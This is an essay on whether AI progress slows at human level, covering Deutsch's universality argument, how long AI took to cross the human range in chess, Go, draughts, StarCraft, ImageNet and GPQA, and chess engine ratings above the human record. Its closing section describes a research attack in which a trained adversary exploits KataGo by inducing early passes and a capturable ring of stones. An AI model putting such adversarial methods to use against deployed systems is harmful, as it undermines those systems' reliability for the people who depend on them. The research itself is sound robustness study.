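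Expanding the brain's speed and memory is also far harder than expanding a computer's. In *David Deutsch*, a conversation with Deutsch, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed that anyone can do it easily. A notebook lets a person store more, but the person still has to read the notes and hold the relevant ones in mind. Deutsch's reply depends on devices that would become part of a person's thinking. Proof that such devices are possible would not show that they will arrive as soon as faster machines do.

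Even if they did, it is unclear whose ability would have grown. A participant in the LessWrong discussion accepts that slow additions to their brain might one day let them understand anything, but doubts that this future self could explain it all to the present one. They compare this to teaching a kindergarten child what group theory implies for semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols without knowing what they were for.

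What counts as human level also depends on which tools people may use. Genewein and colleagues observe that if any tool is allowed, people can match a superintelligent machine at every task by building one and letting it do the work. They avoid this by limiting people to the technology of 2010. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a problem with that technology. Once the tools and the time are fixed, Deutsch's argument no longer rules out a machine that performs far better than people.

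### Whether human understanding has a limit

The argument about hardware cannot establish the conclusion alone, because it also applies to apes. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired it in enough detail. He thinks people differ from apes in their software, so the conclusion depends on the claim that people can in principle reach every explanation.

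Deutsch supports the universality claim by arguing that a realm only superhumans could explain would be no better than the supernatural. But something can have a good explanation that is too long or intricate for a human mind to grasp. He would reply that this is only a shortage of memory, which returns the argument to whether tools can make up for it. One of the LessWrong commenters adds that people could not easily detect a gap in their own understanding, because they cannot think the thoughts that are beyond them.

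Patel challenged the claim that human minds are universal with the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen another animal do so. If the cat is guessing and then testing its guess, creativity can exist in a limited form, and human creativity might be another limited form. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for unfamiliar surroundings, and that the cat creates no new explanation. He may be right about cats, but his answer shows how hard the claim is to test. An observer sees only behaviour, and Deutsch can attribute any impressive behaviour to a program that creates no explanations.

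The same difficulty arises with AI. In the 2019 essay Deutsch wrote that all progress in AI had come from narrowing what programs could consider, as chess programs do when they ignore most moves. This describes recent systems poorly. Genewein and colleagues report that such systems have produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Deutsch could deny that these systems understand their results. But he also expects that formal tests would hinder the creation of a thinking machine, and relies on people to recognise one when they see it. Without a test, nobody can use the supposed jump to universality to date the arrival of human-level AI.

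Differences between people are a further problem for inferring similar performance from shared universality. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He also said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch put most such differences down to culture, knowledge and what people want to learn, and suggested that parents might respond to some unmeasured trait that the twins share. His explanation of the twins is speculative. Even if he is right about the causes, people's abilities today still vary widely, and an improving machine still has to pass through that range.

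### The brain as a universal learner

The LessWrong participant who placed human intelligence near the physical peak relied on a similar idea, that the brain is a universal learner. The phrase suggests a system that can learn any computable pattern given enough experience. Legg and Hutter's remark about specialised senses is a reason to doubt that the brain fits this description, but not a decisive one, because people also learn algebra and chess.

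The conclusion would not follow even if the description were accurate. A learner that tries every combination of a lock will eventually open it, but one that notices a pattern in the numbers may open it on the third attempt. Both can learn the combination, but they differ in how many attempts they need, and that difference is most of what people mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter similarly observe that success in the very long run may need little intelligence.

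They also describe a case in which a small difference in memory determines whether a program can learn the best plan. The environment rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, so the best plan is to alternate between up and down. The simple program with the table of rewards never learns this, because its table does not record its previous action. A version that remembers one more step can learn it. Neither program is a universal computer, so the example does not refute Deutsch's second premise. But it shows how a limit on quantity can become a limit on what a given system can learn, until somebody changes the system.

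### Intelligence without a single scale

All these arguments rely on the assumption that minds can be ranked overall. The writer Kevin Kelly rejected this assumption in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of acorns outperforms people at one kind of thinking without ranking above them overall.

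Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop the objection in more detail. They accept roughly the same informal definition as Legg and Hutter, and agree that general intelligence comes in degrees. But they see no non-arbitrary way to combine the many possible goals and environments into one number. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give it a very different value.

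Changing the weights can change which system ranks higher, even if the systems themselves stay the same. Suppose system A scores 90% on proofs and 20% on planning a household's week, and system B scores 60% on both. If the two tasks count equally, B leads by 60 to 55. If proofs count double, A leads by 67 to 60.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make. They add that human level is a vague and shifting standard, based on the tasks and surroundings that suit our species. People cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, yet few would count this against their general intelligence.

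The Legg-Hutter measure is the most serious attempt to avoid arbitrary weights, since it takes its weights from the theory of computation. But Leike and Hutter's results support the sceptics, because choosing a reference machine also means choosing weights. People's scores on different mental tests correlate, and many psychologists summarise them with a single general factor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a correlation within one species need not hold for other kinds of mind. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but people don't generally conclude from this that the models can do everything an average person can. Researchers can test statistically whether AI systems' scores share a common factor, but even a strong factor would only summarise the tasks they had chosen to include.

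Some overall comparisons are still meaningful despite this objection. If one system does better than another at every task, it scores higher overall under any positive weights. A machine that outperformed the best people at everything anyone cared about would therefore be above human level. Until then, the date when AI reaches human level overall depends on the weights, and so does any apparent slowdown around that date. On a single task, such as winning at chess or reading an X-ray, it is usually clear which performer is better, so researchers can still ask when AI passes human level, whether progress slows and whether performance has a ceiling.

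## How wide the human range is and how long AI took to cross it

The best-known case for a narrow human range comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, drew a line to represent intelligence. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein are all near its left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. Distance on the line represents difference in brain design. Einstein and the least able person both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein may have had some minor genetic advantages, but a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both of theirs. In the full essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006 and said Einstein should be "way off on the right".

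The essay gives no dates, but readers took a forecast from it. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes that forecast. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it could reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. Alexander had found this convincing until he saw how long computers took to improve at particular tasks. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from one human level to the other.

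The forecast depends on two assumptions. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that human brains are similar in design. The second is that engineers can get quickly from one design to a similar one.

### How long the crossings took

Much of the contrary evidence comes from AI Impacts, a group that researches the history and future of AI. Its *The range of human intelligence* starts with differences between people. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the bottom ones. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. Such ratios depend on the unit, though. A zero means the questions were too hard for the entrant, and doesn't measure how far they were behind the winner.

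The group then looked at how long programs took to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. The table also shows how long they spent below the range, counted from the first known attempt.

| Task | Years below the human range | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | 1957: a program plays at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating | 2006: a program's rating passes the best human rating | About 49 years |
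| Go | Under 19 | Before 1987: programs play better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Under 10 | About 1956, and by 1961 at the latest | 1994: Chinook draws six games with the champion | Over 33 years, probably about 38 |
| StarCraft | About 0 | 1998: programs can beat someone new to the game | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 20 years, to high professional level only |
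| ImageNet | Over 14 | 2012: a program beats untrained people | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 years |

In chess, the date when AI passed the best human players is better established than the date when it entered the human range. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not prove a higher rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore uses 2006, when a program called Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2,902, higher than any person had reached by 2020. The comparison is approximate because the program's rating comes from a Swedish list of chess computers and the human ratings come from another list. The starting date comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it. Another unsourced graph shows a program above 1,000 points in about 1950. Depending on the dates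 chosen, AI took between 40 and 56 years to cross the human range.

Early Go programs did not play in tournaments and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses by one successful program's author and by a Go wiki. For the end point, Grace adds to the evidence from AlphaGo's three-game match against Ke Jie in May 2017. A version from that October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. If ratings work as Elo assumed, the October version would be the favourite against Ke Jie as long as the May version had more than an 11% chance of beating him in each game.

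The evidence for the draughts dates is weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia, where the group found contradictions. It dates the start of the crossing to a 1956 television demonstration of a program whose strength is unclear. The end date rests on a 1994 match between the program Chinook and the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of cancer after six draws. Chinook had therefore roughly equalled him but not beaten him.

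*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) combines evidence from two different games. It bases the start of the crossing on private conversations with people who write programs for the original StarCraft, but AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II. The professional AlphaStar beat 5–0 seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Many observers complained that AlphaStar had won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) thinks this is mostly right.

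The human range for classifying ImageNet photographs is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its untrained level on five people, staff and friends, who took the test with no time limit. With five guesses per picture, they classified between 74% and 89% of the pictures correctly, with a median of 81%. The trained level is the 5.1% error rate of one person who had practised on a few hundred images. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* also uses the ImageNet contest, but defines a beginner as someone who makes twice as many errors as that person and a superhuman program as one that makes half as many. By those definitions, AI took four years to cross the range, from 2013 to 2017.

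The measured time depends heavily on the start and end points chosen. The same study gives 18 years for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, from a program that was "better than average" in 1997 to one that nobody could beat in 2015. But being unbeatable is a higher standard than being better than the best person. Polaris, a program developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, and stopping there would nearly halve the time. The 1997 starting point is also too high. Nobody recorded when programs passed beginners, because developers tested them almost entirely against professionals and other programs.

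The other case is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says programs took about ten years to get from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates it gives, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. The 1996 program detected 88% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy eyes, while ophthalmologists averaged 82% and 95%. Several later programs found more cases but raised more false alarms, and none matched the doctors on both measures until Google's did in 2016. So AI can take decades to cross the top part of the human range, even on a narrow visual task.

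### Why similar brains can perform so differently

Machines took decades to get from the ability of one person to that of another, which may seem odd if human brains are so alike. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, answers with an analogy to rocket cars that look almost identical, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others can barely move. The slowest car has a broken fuel tank, but it contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs, and an afternoon's repair would make it fast. An amateur who builds a car that matches the slowest one shouldn't expect it to match the fastest soon, because it contains none of that design work.

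Grace also points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of a dead brain long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass a living one.

The harmful mutations that Bostrom mentions could produce such differences between people. New mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them. The variation that remains depends on how often they arise, how much harm they do and how strongly selection acts. None of these factors reflects how hard it would be to design a better brain, so people would vary in intelligence whether that were easy or hard.

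This means we can't infer a short crossing from the similarity of human brains, but it doesn't show that the crossing must be long. AI Impacts accepts that we can't infer much about the pace of AI from the variation among people without knowing why they differ. A developer may also be in a different position from the amateur. If a weak and a strong AI system share a design and differ mainly in size, the developer can get from the weak one to the strong one by buying more computing power.

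Alexander thought that mutations left too much unexplained, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than that between an average person and Einstein. He considered three other explanations:

- People may be using the wrong hardware. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it only runs the game Minecraft, and who builds a slow calculator out of blocks inside the game. If brains evolved for other purposes and play chess in a similarly roundabout way, a weak player uses very little of the brain's power and a strong player uses more.
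- AI may be superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, with an average that falls in the human range. In 2017, self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people but coped worse with ice or with animals on the road.
- The human range may really be wide. On an invented scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the least able person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Even steady progress would then spend most of its time among humans.

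Alexander objected to the idea about hardware by pointing to driving. It relies on the vision and coordination that brains evolved for, yet self-driving cars had stayed for some time between the worst and the best human drivers. But the table gives the idea some support. Programs entered the human range in chess and StarCraft almost at once, since someone who has just learned the rules plays very badly. They needed more than 14 years to reach even the untrained level in recognising objects, which people do without effort.

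He was also surprised that a mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills so often averages out within the human range. A reader of the post had a good answer, which was that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, and not, for example, between an accountant and a spreadsheet.

Alexander offered brain size as weak evidence that the human range is truly wide. In a sample of 46 men, brain size varied from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. The difference between the largest and smallest human brains in the sample was thus almost as great as the difference between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain. Among people, however, brain size is only loosely related to intelligence. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) puts the correlation at about one third.

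A wide human range would take AI longer to cross, but Alexander thought it also gave reason to worry. Evolution got from apes to humans quickly, so intelligence might be easy to increase once the basic design works.

### Training or general ability

A reader's comment on Grace's article raises a more serious difficulty for the evidence from games. A chess champion differs from a beginner in years of practice as well as in general intelligence. Practice could account for almost all of the gap between them, and then the forty years AI took to cross it would be weak evidence about the range of general intelligence. The reader compares this to training a language model on all kinds of text and then on questions about British history. The second stage would greatly improve its scores on British history but might hardly change its general ability. People may also choose games like chess for competition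 because practice makes such a difference to how well someone plays.

The two human levels on ImageNet support the reader's objection, because one comes from people who had practised and the other from people who had not. The objection weakens the case against Yudkowsky's drawing, which was about brains, not skills. But it also weakens the forecast, because most of what makes a scientist or an engineer useful also comes from training. If AI has to acquire those skills, the time it takes to learn them matters, however wide the range of native ability is.

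### The recent crossings

GPQA is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry whose questions are meant to require graduate study. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject scored 65% in late 2023, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves. The best AI model scored 39%. Within roughly a year, models had passed the experts, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7% in December 2024. On tests of this kind, models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years.

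General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* covers more of the human range. It places people and AI models on one scale, using their results on about 30 technical and scientific tests. Models passed the average person in December 2022, skilled people from other fields in February 2024 and specialists in May 2025. In March 2026 the lab forecast that models would reach top performers, such as winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, in October 2027. If so, they will have gone from the level of the average person to that of top performers in just under five years. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on average, and at that rate would have taken 32 years to get from an average player's 1,500 to the human record of 2,882.

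The upper part of the range also looks wide on the lab's scale. Specialists score 2.0 points above the average person, and top performers score another 2.0 above the specialists. But the scores for most groups of people are based on only two to four results, and the lab left out eight tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. With those tests included, the average person scored higher than the specialists.

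Part of the contrast with the older crossings comes from the choice of start and end points. The chess figure covers the time from beginner to champion level, while the GPQA figure starts with a model that already scored 39% and ends at the level of ordinary specialists. On Diamond, a selection of the GPQA questions, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a score of 22% for highly educated people from other fields. Random guessing would score 25%, so a program that guessed would already have been within the human range. Specialists scored 70% in one study and 81% in another, and they differ from the people in other fields mainly in what they have studied.

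Recent tests are also too new to show a slow crossing. GPQA appeared in late 2023, so any crossing observed on it by 2026 must have taken less than three years. A list of completed crossings leaves out tasks such as driving, where AI has moved slowly through the human range.

The human range is also narrower on the tests than in chess. In log-odds, the distance from a beginner to the best human rating in chess is about 12. It is 1.5 from the untrained to the trained level on ImageNet, and 1.9 from 39% to the higher specialist score of 81% on GPQA. Comparing exam marks with game results is rough, but it suggests that the programs had about six times as far to go in chess as on GPQA.

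A shorter distance explains only part of the difference in crossing times, because AI also improved faster on some tasks than on others. Chess programs gained about 0.25 in log-odds a year, image classifiers about 0.45 between 2012 and 2015, and models on GPQA about 2.4 in roughly a year. The models would have needed almost eight years to reach the specialists if GPQA scores had risen at the pace of chess.

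Larger investment explains some of the faster pace. Grace reports that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time computing power doubles, so the 2,100 points they gained between 1957 and 2006 correspond to 35 to 70 doublings. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, those doublings would take 11 to 21 years, which is far less than the 49 years they actually took but much longer than the recent crossings.

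More general methods probably account for much of the rest. Researchers wrote separate algorithms for chess, Go, poker and backgammon, and progress in one did little for the others. Developers improve a language model for many purposes at once, so its scores rise on many tests. ImageNet also fits this explanation. Programs had spent more than 14 years below the level of untrained people before deep learning, which researchers also use for speech and text, took them past the level of trained people in three years. But nobody has separated the effects of method and money, because both changed over the same years. Counting only the last year before a crossing also leaves out the decades of neural network research that produced these models.

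### What a slow crossing implies

The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on both the width of the range and the pace of progress, so a long crossing could mean only that progress was slow. Comparing the crossing time with the time programs spent below the range partly corrects for this. In chess, draughts and StarCraft, nearly all the progress up to the level of the best players took place inside the human range, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's drawing suggests if it applies to skills. On ImageNet, most of the time passed below the range, as the drawing would suggest. The human range is therefore wide on some tasks and narrow on others, and no single crossing time applies to AI in general.

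Grace gives a reason to expect slow progress overall even if AI crosses the human range quickly in some skills. When a job requires many skills and AI masters them at different times, AI's performance on the whole job improves gradually. She also suggests why general AI might progress faster than chess programs did. She very roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points, five to ten times the gain from doubling a chess computer's power. But the estimate extrapolates from a weak correlation among people to brains far larger than anyone has, so it shows little more than that faster progress is possible.

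AI took decades to cross the human range in both draughts and chess. Such slow progress counts against the idea that the range is narrow, but it doesn't show whether there is a ceiling above it. In draughts, AI Impacts notes, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and Tinsley and Chinook had already drawn six games in a row. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound for chess.

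## Game ratings above the human champion

Programs have played chess since the 1950s and have been better than the best human player for the past twenty years, so their progress can be compared before and after they reached human level. They gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, when the best program first passed the human record. AI Impacts puts the best program at 2,902 points in 2006 and 3,558 in July 2020, a gain of about 47 a year. On these figures, progress did not slow down at human level.

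### The chess record since 2006

The ratings from 2006 onwards come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays chess programs, or engines, against one another. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses the same list, so its graph is not an independent check. Two other volunteer groups, CCRL and CEGT, keep their own lists, which provide an independent check. *ELO progression measured by year*, on rebel13.nl, gives the best engine on each of their lists for every year from 2006 to October 2021.

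Pohl (2026) has a consistent series for the most recent years. He tests versions of Stockfish, a free engine that dominates computer tournaments, by having each play 3,000 games against Stockfish 19 on the same type of computer. His list gives 3,811 points to Stockfish 16 (June 2023), 3,905 to Stockfish 19 (September 2026), and 3,920 to a development version from November 2026. Computer Chess Index (2026) compares versions of Stockfish from 2016 onwards on one model of processor. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) extends the Swedish series to May 2023, when an engine called Lc0 reached 3,610 after 297 games.

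| Rating list | Period | Best rating at start and end | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (1957) and SSDF (2006) | 1957–2006 | 800 to 2,902 | 43 |
| SSDF | 2006–2020 | 2,902 to 3,558 | 47 |
| CCRL, one processor | 2006–2021 | 2,921 to 3,506 | 39 |
| CEGT, one processor | 2006–2021 | 2,807 to 3,585 | 52 |
| SSDF | 2020–2023 | 3,558 to 3,610 | 18 |
| Computer Chess Index, slowest games | 2020–2026 | 3,530 to 3,665 | 25 |
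| Pohl | 2023–2026 | 3,811 to 3,905 | 30 |

Each list has its own zero point, so 3,905 on Pohl's list is not equivalent to 3,905 on another. The yearly gains are easier to compare, and they show no sign of a slowdown until 2021. On CCRL the best engine gained about 36 points a year from 2006 to 2014 and 43 a year from 2014 to 2021, and on CEGT the pace rose from about 43 to 63.

The gains since 2020 are smaller on three lists, but not on a fourth, the list of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Chessdom's *New record* reports that Stockfish gained 185 points there in about four years, or 46 a year. If progress did slow, it did so when engines were already almost 700 points above the human record. With a gap that large, the best human player would be expected to score two points in a hundred games under the Elo formula.

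### What weakens the comparison

The difference of four points a year between the two periods means very little, because the starting point is uncertain enough to reverse it. If a program had reached 1,000 points in 1950, as one of AI Impacts' unsourced graphs shows, the pace below the human record was 34 points a year. If the 1957 program should be rated at 400 points instead of 800, the pace was 51, and progress slowed slightly after engines passed people.

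A shorter series avoids this problem. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the SSDF list from 1984 to 2018, which covers 22 years before engines passed the human record and 12 years after. AI Impacts fits a straight line to the ratings and finds "very regular progress" apart from a jump in 2008, worth about four years of normal gains.

That jump shows how hardware changes affect the ratings. In 2008 the SSDF moved some engines from a 1,200-megahertz processor to a much faster one, just as a strong new engine, Deep Rybka 3, joined the list. The average engine gained 120 points. Without that gain, the pace from 2006 to 2020 would have been 38 points a year instead of 47. But subtracting it makes the comparison unfair in the other direction, because hardware also improved before 2006.

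The human chess rating record has risen too. Magnus Carlsen set the current record of 2,882 points in 2014, and AI Impacts thinks it is probably higher than it would have been if top players had not been able to learn from engines.

Ratings above human level also come almost entirely from games between engines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports 1,000 games between Stockfish and Rebel 6.0, an engine from the 1990s. Stockfish won every game, which shows that it is better but not by how much. The gap between a modern engine and a person is hard to measure for the same reason, so testers infer it from a chain of engines of intermediate strength.

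Rating gaps along that chain depend on which opponents the engines play. When Stockfish's developers tested versions of the engine against one another, Stockfish 13 came out 631 points above Stockfish 3. On CCRL, where both played many different engines, the gap was 379 points. Pohl says engines have had no "realistic" Elo since they became superhuman, and he calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo.

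### Draws near perfect play

Strong engines seldom lose to one another, which compresses their ratings. Pohl started his games from openings he designed to reduce draws, but 63% of the games were still drawn. White won nearly all the others, with Black winning only 41 of the 39,000 games.

Suppose that each new version of an engine makes half as many losing mistakes as the one before. The first new version wins 8% of its games against the old one, loses 4% and draws the rest. It therefore scores 52%, which puts it 14 Elo points ahead. The next version wins 4% of its games against that one and loses 2%, so it scores 51% and leads by only 7 points. The rating gain has halved even though the developers removed the same share of the remaining mistakes each time.

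For example, Stockfish's developers report that version 18, from January 2026, is up to 46 points stronger than version 17 and wins four times as many game pairs as it loses, where a pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed. Without the drawn pairs, that 4-to-1 ratio corresponds to a difference of 241 points. A participant in the forum discussion *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* recommends a rating based only on wins and losses, because gains on that scale do not shrink as engines get more time to calculate.

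Other testers find a smaller gap between the same two versions. It is 29 points on Pohl's list and 10 to 31 on Computer Chess Index, depending on the speed of the games. In SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's tournament, version 18 was ahead by just 3 points, and about 73% of the leading engines' games were draws. In a 2024 forum post, *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, Barua complained that one CCRL list even ranked newer versions of Stockfish below an older one.

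Computer Chess Index tests each version at three speeds, which helps separate the effect of draws from a general slowdown. The table shows the change from Stockfish 11 to 12 in a separate column. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, added a neural network. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers describes the release as an unusually large improvement.

| Starting time on each player's clock | Points per year, November 2016 to January 2020 | Points gained by Stockfish 12 | Points per year, September 2020 to January 2026 |
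|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 39 | 168 | 42 |
| 1 minute | 32 | 105 | 26 |
| 2 minutes 24 seconds | 41 | 90 | 25 |

Apart from the jump, progress in the fastest games did not slow. In the slower games, the rate of progress fell by between a fifth and two-fifths. Engines make more mistakes when they have less time, so a better engine still has many mistakes to exploit in a fast game. We would expect this pattern if draws were compressing the ratings.

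Draws expose a flaw in the rating unit, but they can also reflect a limit of the game. If neither side makes a losing mistake, a stronger player on either side could not have won against the same moves. The flattening of ratings in slow games may therefore be an early sign of a real ceiling, set by the rules of chess and far above the best human.

### Whether anyone can pass 4,000

The journalist Frederic Friedel, who co-founded the chess company ChessBase, puts that ceiling at a rating of about 4,000, which he predicts no person or program will ever exceed (*Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, 2026). He argues that chess is a draw when both sides play well enough, and that a sufficiently strong player can steer any game to a draw. Such a player would never lose points to an equal, however fast the opponent's computer was.

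The article is mostly a conversation with ChatGPT and contains no calculation that leads to 4,000. In about 2010, one reader estimated a perfect player's rating at 3,800 by extrapolating the rise in draws as engines got stronger and had more time. He now thinks 3,700 may be closer.

The main idea is sound if chess is a draw, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Two perfect players would then always draw, so neither could build a lead. The figure of 4,000 is much less secure, since ratings depend on the list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) shows 16 engines above 4,000 at Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. The top engine, Reckless, has 4,101. Stockfish 18 has 4,093 on that list and 3,829 on the list for another variant, Chess324. Neither list covers ordinary chess, so they don't contradict Friedel's prediction,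 but the same program can be rated above or below 4,000 depending on who measures it and how.

A perfect player's rating would also depend on its style. Of two engines that never make a losing mistake, one might draw a position that the other would win by playing moves that are harder to answer. The second engine would score more points against weaker opponents and so have the higher rating.

### Computing power behind the steady gains

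A rating can rise in a straight line while the resources behind it rise steeply. According to the post about old engines, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish between 2013 and 2021. With eight times the computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, or about 63 for each of the three doublings. That is slightly more than the 30 to 60 points per doubling that Grace reports. Stockfish 13 was 379 points stronger than Stockfish 3 on CCRL, so faster hardware explains about half the progress over those years and better programming the other half. The tests used only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

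If each doubling of effective compute adds 63 points, an engine that gains 47 points a year must double its effective compute every sixteen months. At that rate, effective compute grows more than a thousandfold from 2006 to 2020. For someone who starts with one processor, the first doubling requires one more processor and the tenth requires 512 more, but each adds the same 63 points.

Chess therefore had steeply diminishing returns while its ratings rose steadily. Those diminishing returns would make human level special only if the gain per doubling had dropped at around 2,900 points, and these records show no sign of that.

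There are signs that the rating gain from each doubling of speed has dropped since. Stockfish's developers wrote that version 17 could analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings. On Computer Chess Index, version 17 is 75 points stronger than version 14 in the slowest games and 113 points stronger in the fastest, so each doubling was worth at most 29 points in the slowest games and 44 in the fastest. Draws probably explain part of the drop.

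Improving chess engines also takes computing power. CCRL adjusts thinking time to match a reference processor, so much of the gain on its list must come from better engines. But developers now improve engines by training neural networks. Stockfish's developers trained version 18's network on more than 100 billion positions and used hundreds of billions for version 19.

The gain of 63 points per doubling also gives a rough check on how far engines are above people. In 2020, Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, or 630 points. The SSDF list put the best engine 676 points above the human record that year. Both numbers are approximate, but they came from different methods.

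### Draughts, Go and StarCraft

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues, who had built the draughts program Chinook, proved that English draughts is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A program that uses their results from the starting position never loses, and no future program can improve on that. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, drew six games with Chinook in 1994, which suggests that he was already close to perfect play. A graph of draughts ratings would flatten near human level because perfect play in draughts happens to be within reach of an exceptional person.

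Go programs show no sign of such a ceiling. They continued to improve after AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017. The October 2017 version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which made it about 360 Elo points stronger, although games between closely related programs tend to exaggerate such gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that ELF OpenGo, a program from another team, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, a free program from 2019, beat ELF OpenGo after the equivalent of 513 days of training on a single V100 graphics processor. By 2022 KataGo had received the equivalent of more than 15,000 days and was stronger still. Its training continues with the help of volunteers, and its website announced a "very strong large model" in April 2026.

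Go has no equivalent of the long chess lists, so these results show that programs kept improving above human level, but not how fast. Handicap games give some idea of the margin. The Korean champion Shin Jin-seo recently beat KataGo two games to one after starting with two extra stones. Before there were strong programs, Go players said that a top professional would need three stones against a perfect opponent. If that guess was about right, perfect play may not be very far above today's programs.

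The record of StarCraft II ends too early to show whether AI systems slow down at human level. In 2019 Oriol Vinyals and his colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the highest league for human players. DeepMind then turned to other problems, and little public work has followed on building stronger players. AlphaStar's rating stopped rising because its developers stopped working on it, so this isn't evidence of a ceiling. StarCraft also shouldn't be counted among the games where machines went far beyond people.

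### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. A Go program normally trains by playing against itself, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more positions before each move.

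The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attack failed completely once KataGo followed a simple rule restricting when it could pass.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

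The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it wins 97% of its games against KataGo. On the Elo scale, that win rate implies a rating 600 points higher than KataGo's. The amateurs who beat the adversary would have to be rated higher still, even though KataGo would easily beat them. Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Earlier research had suggested that this assumption becomes more reliable as players of real games get stronger, but it fails here for one of the strongest Go players.

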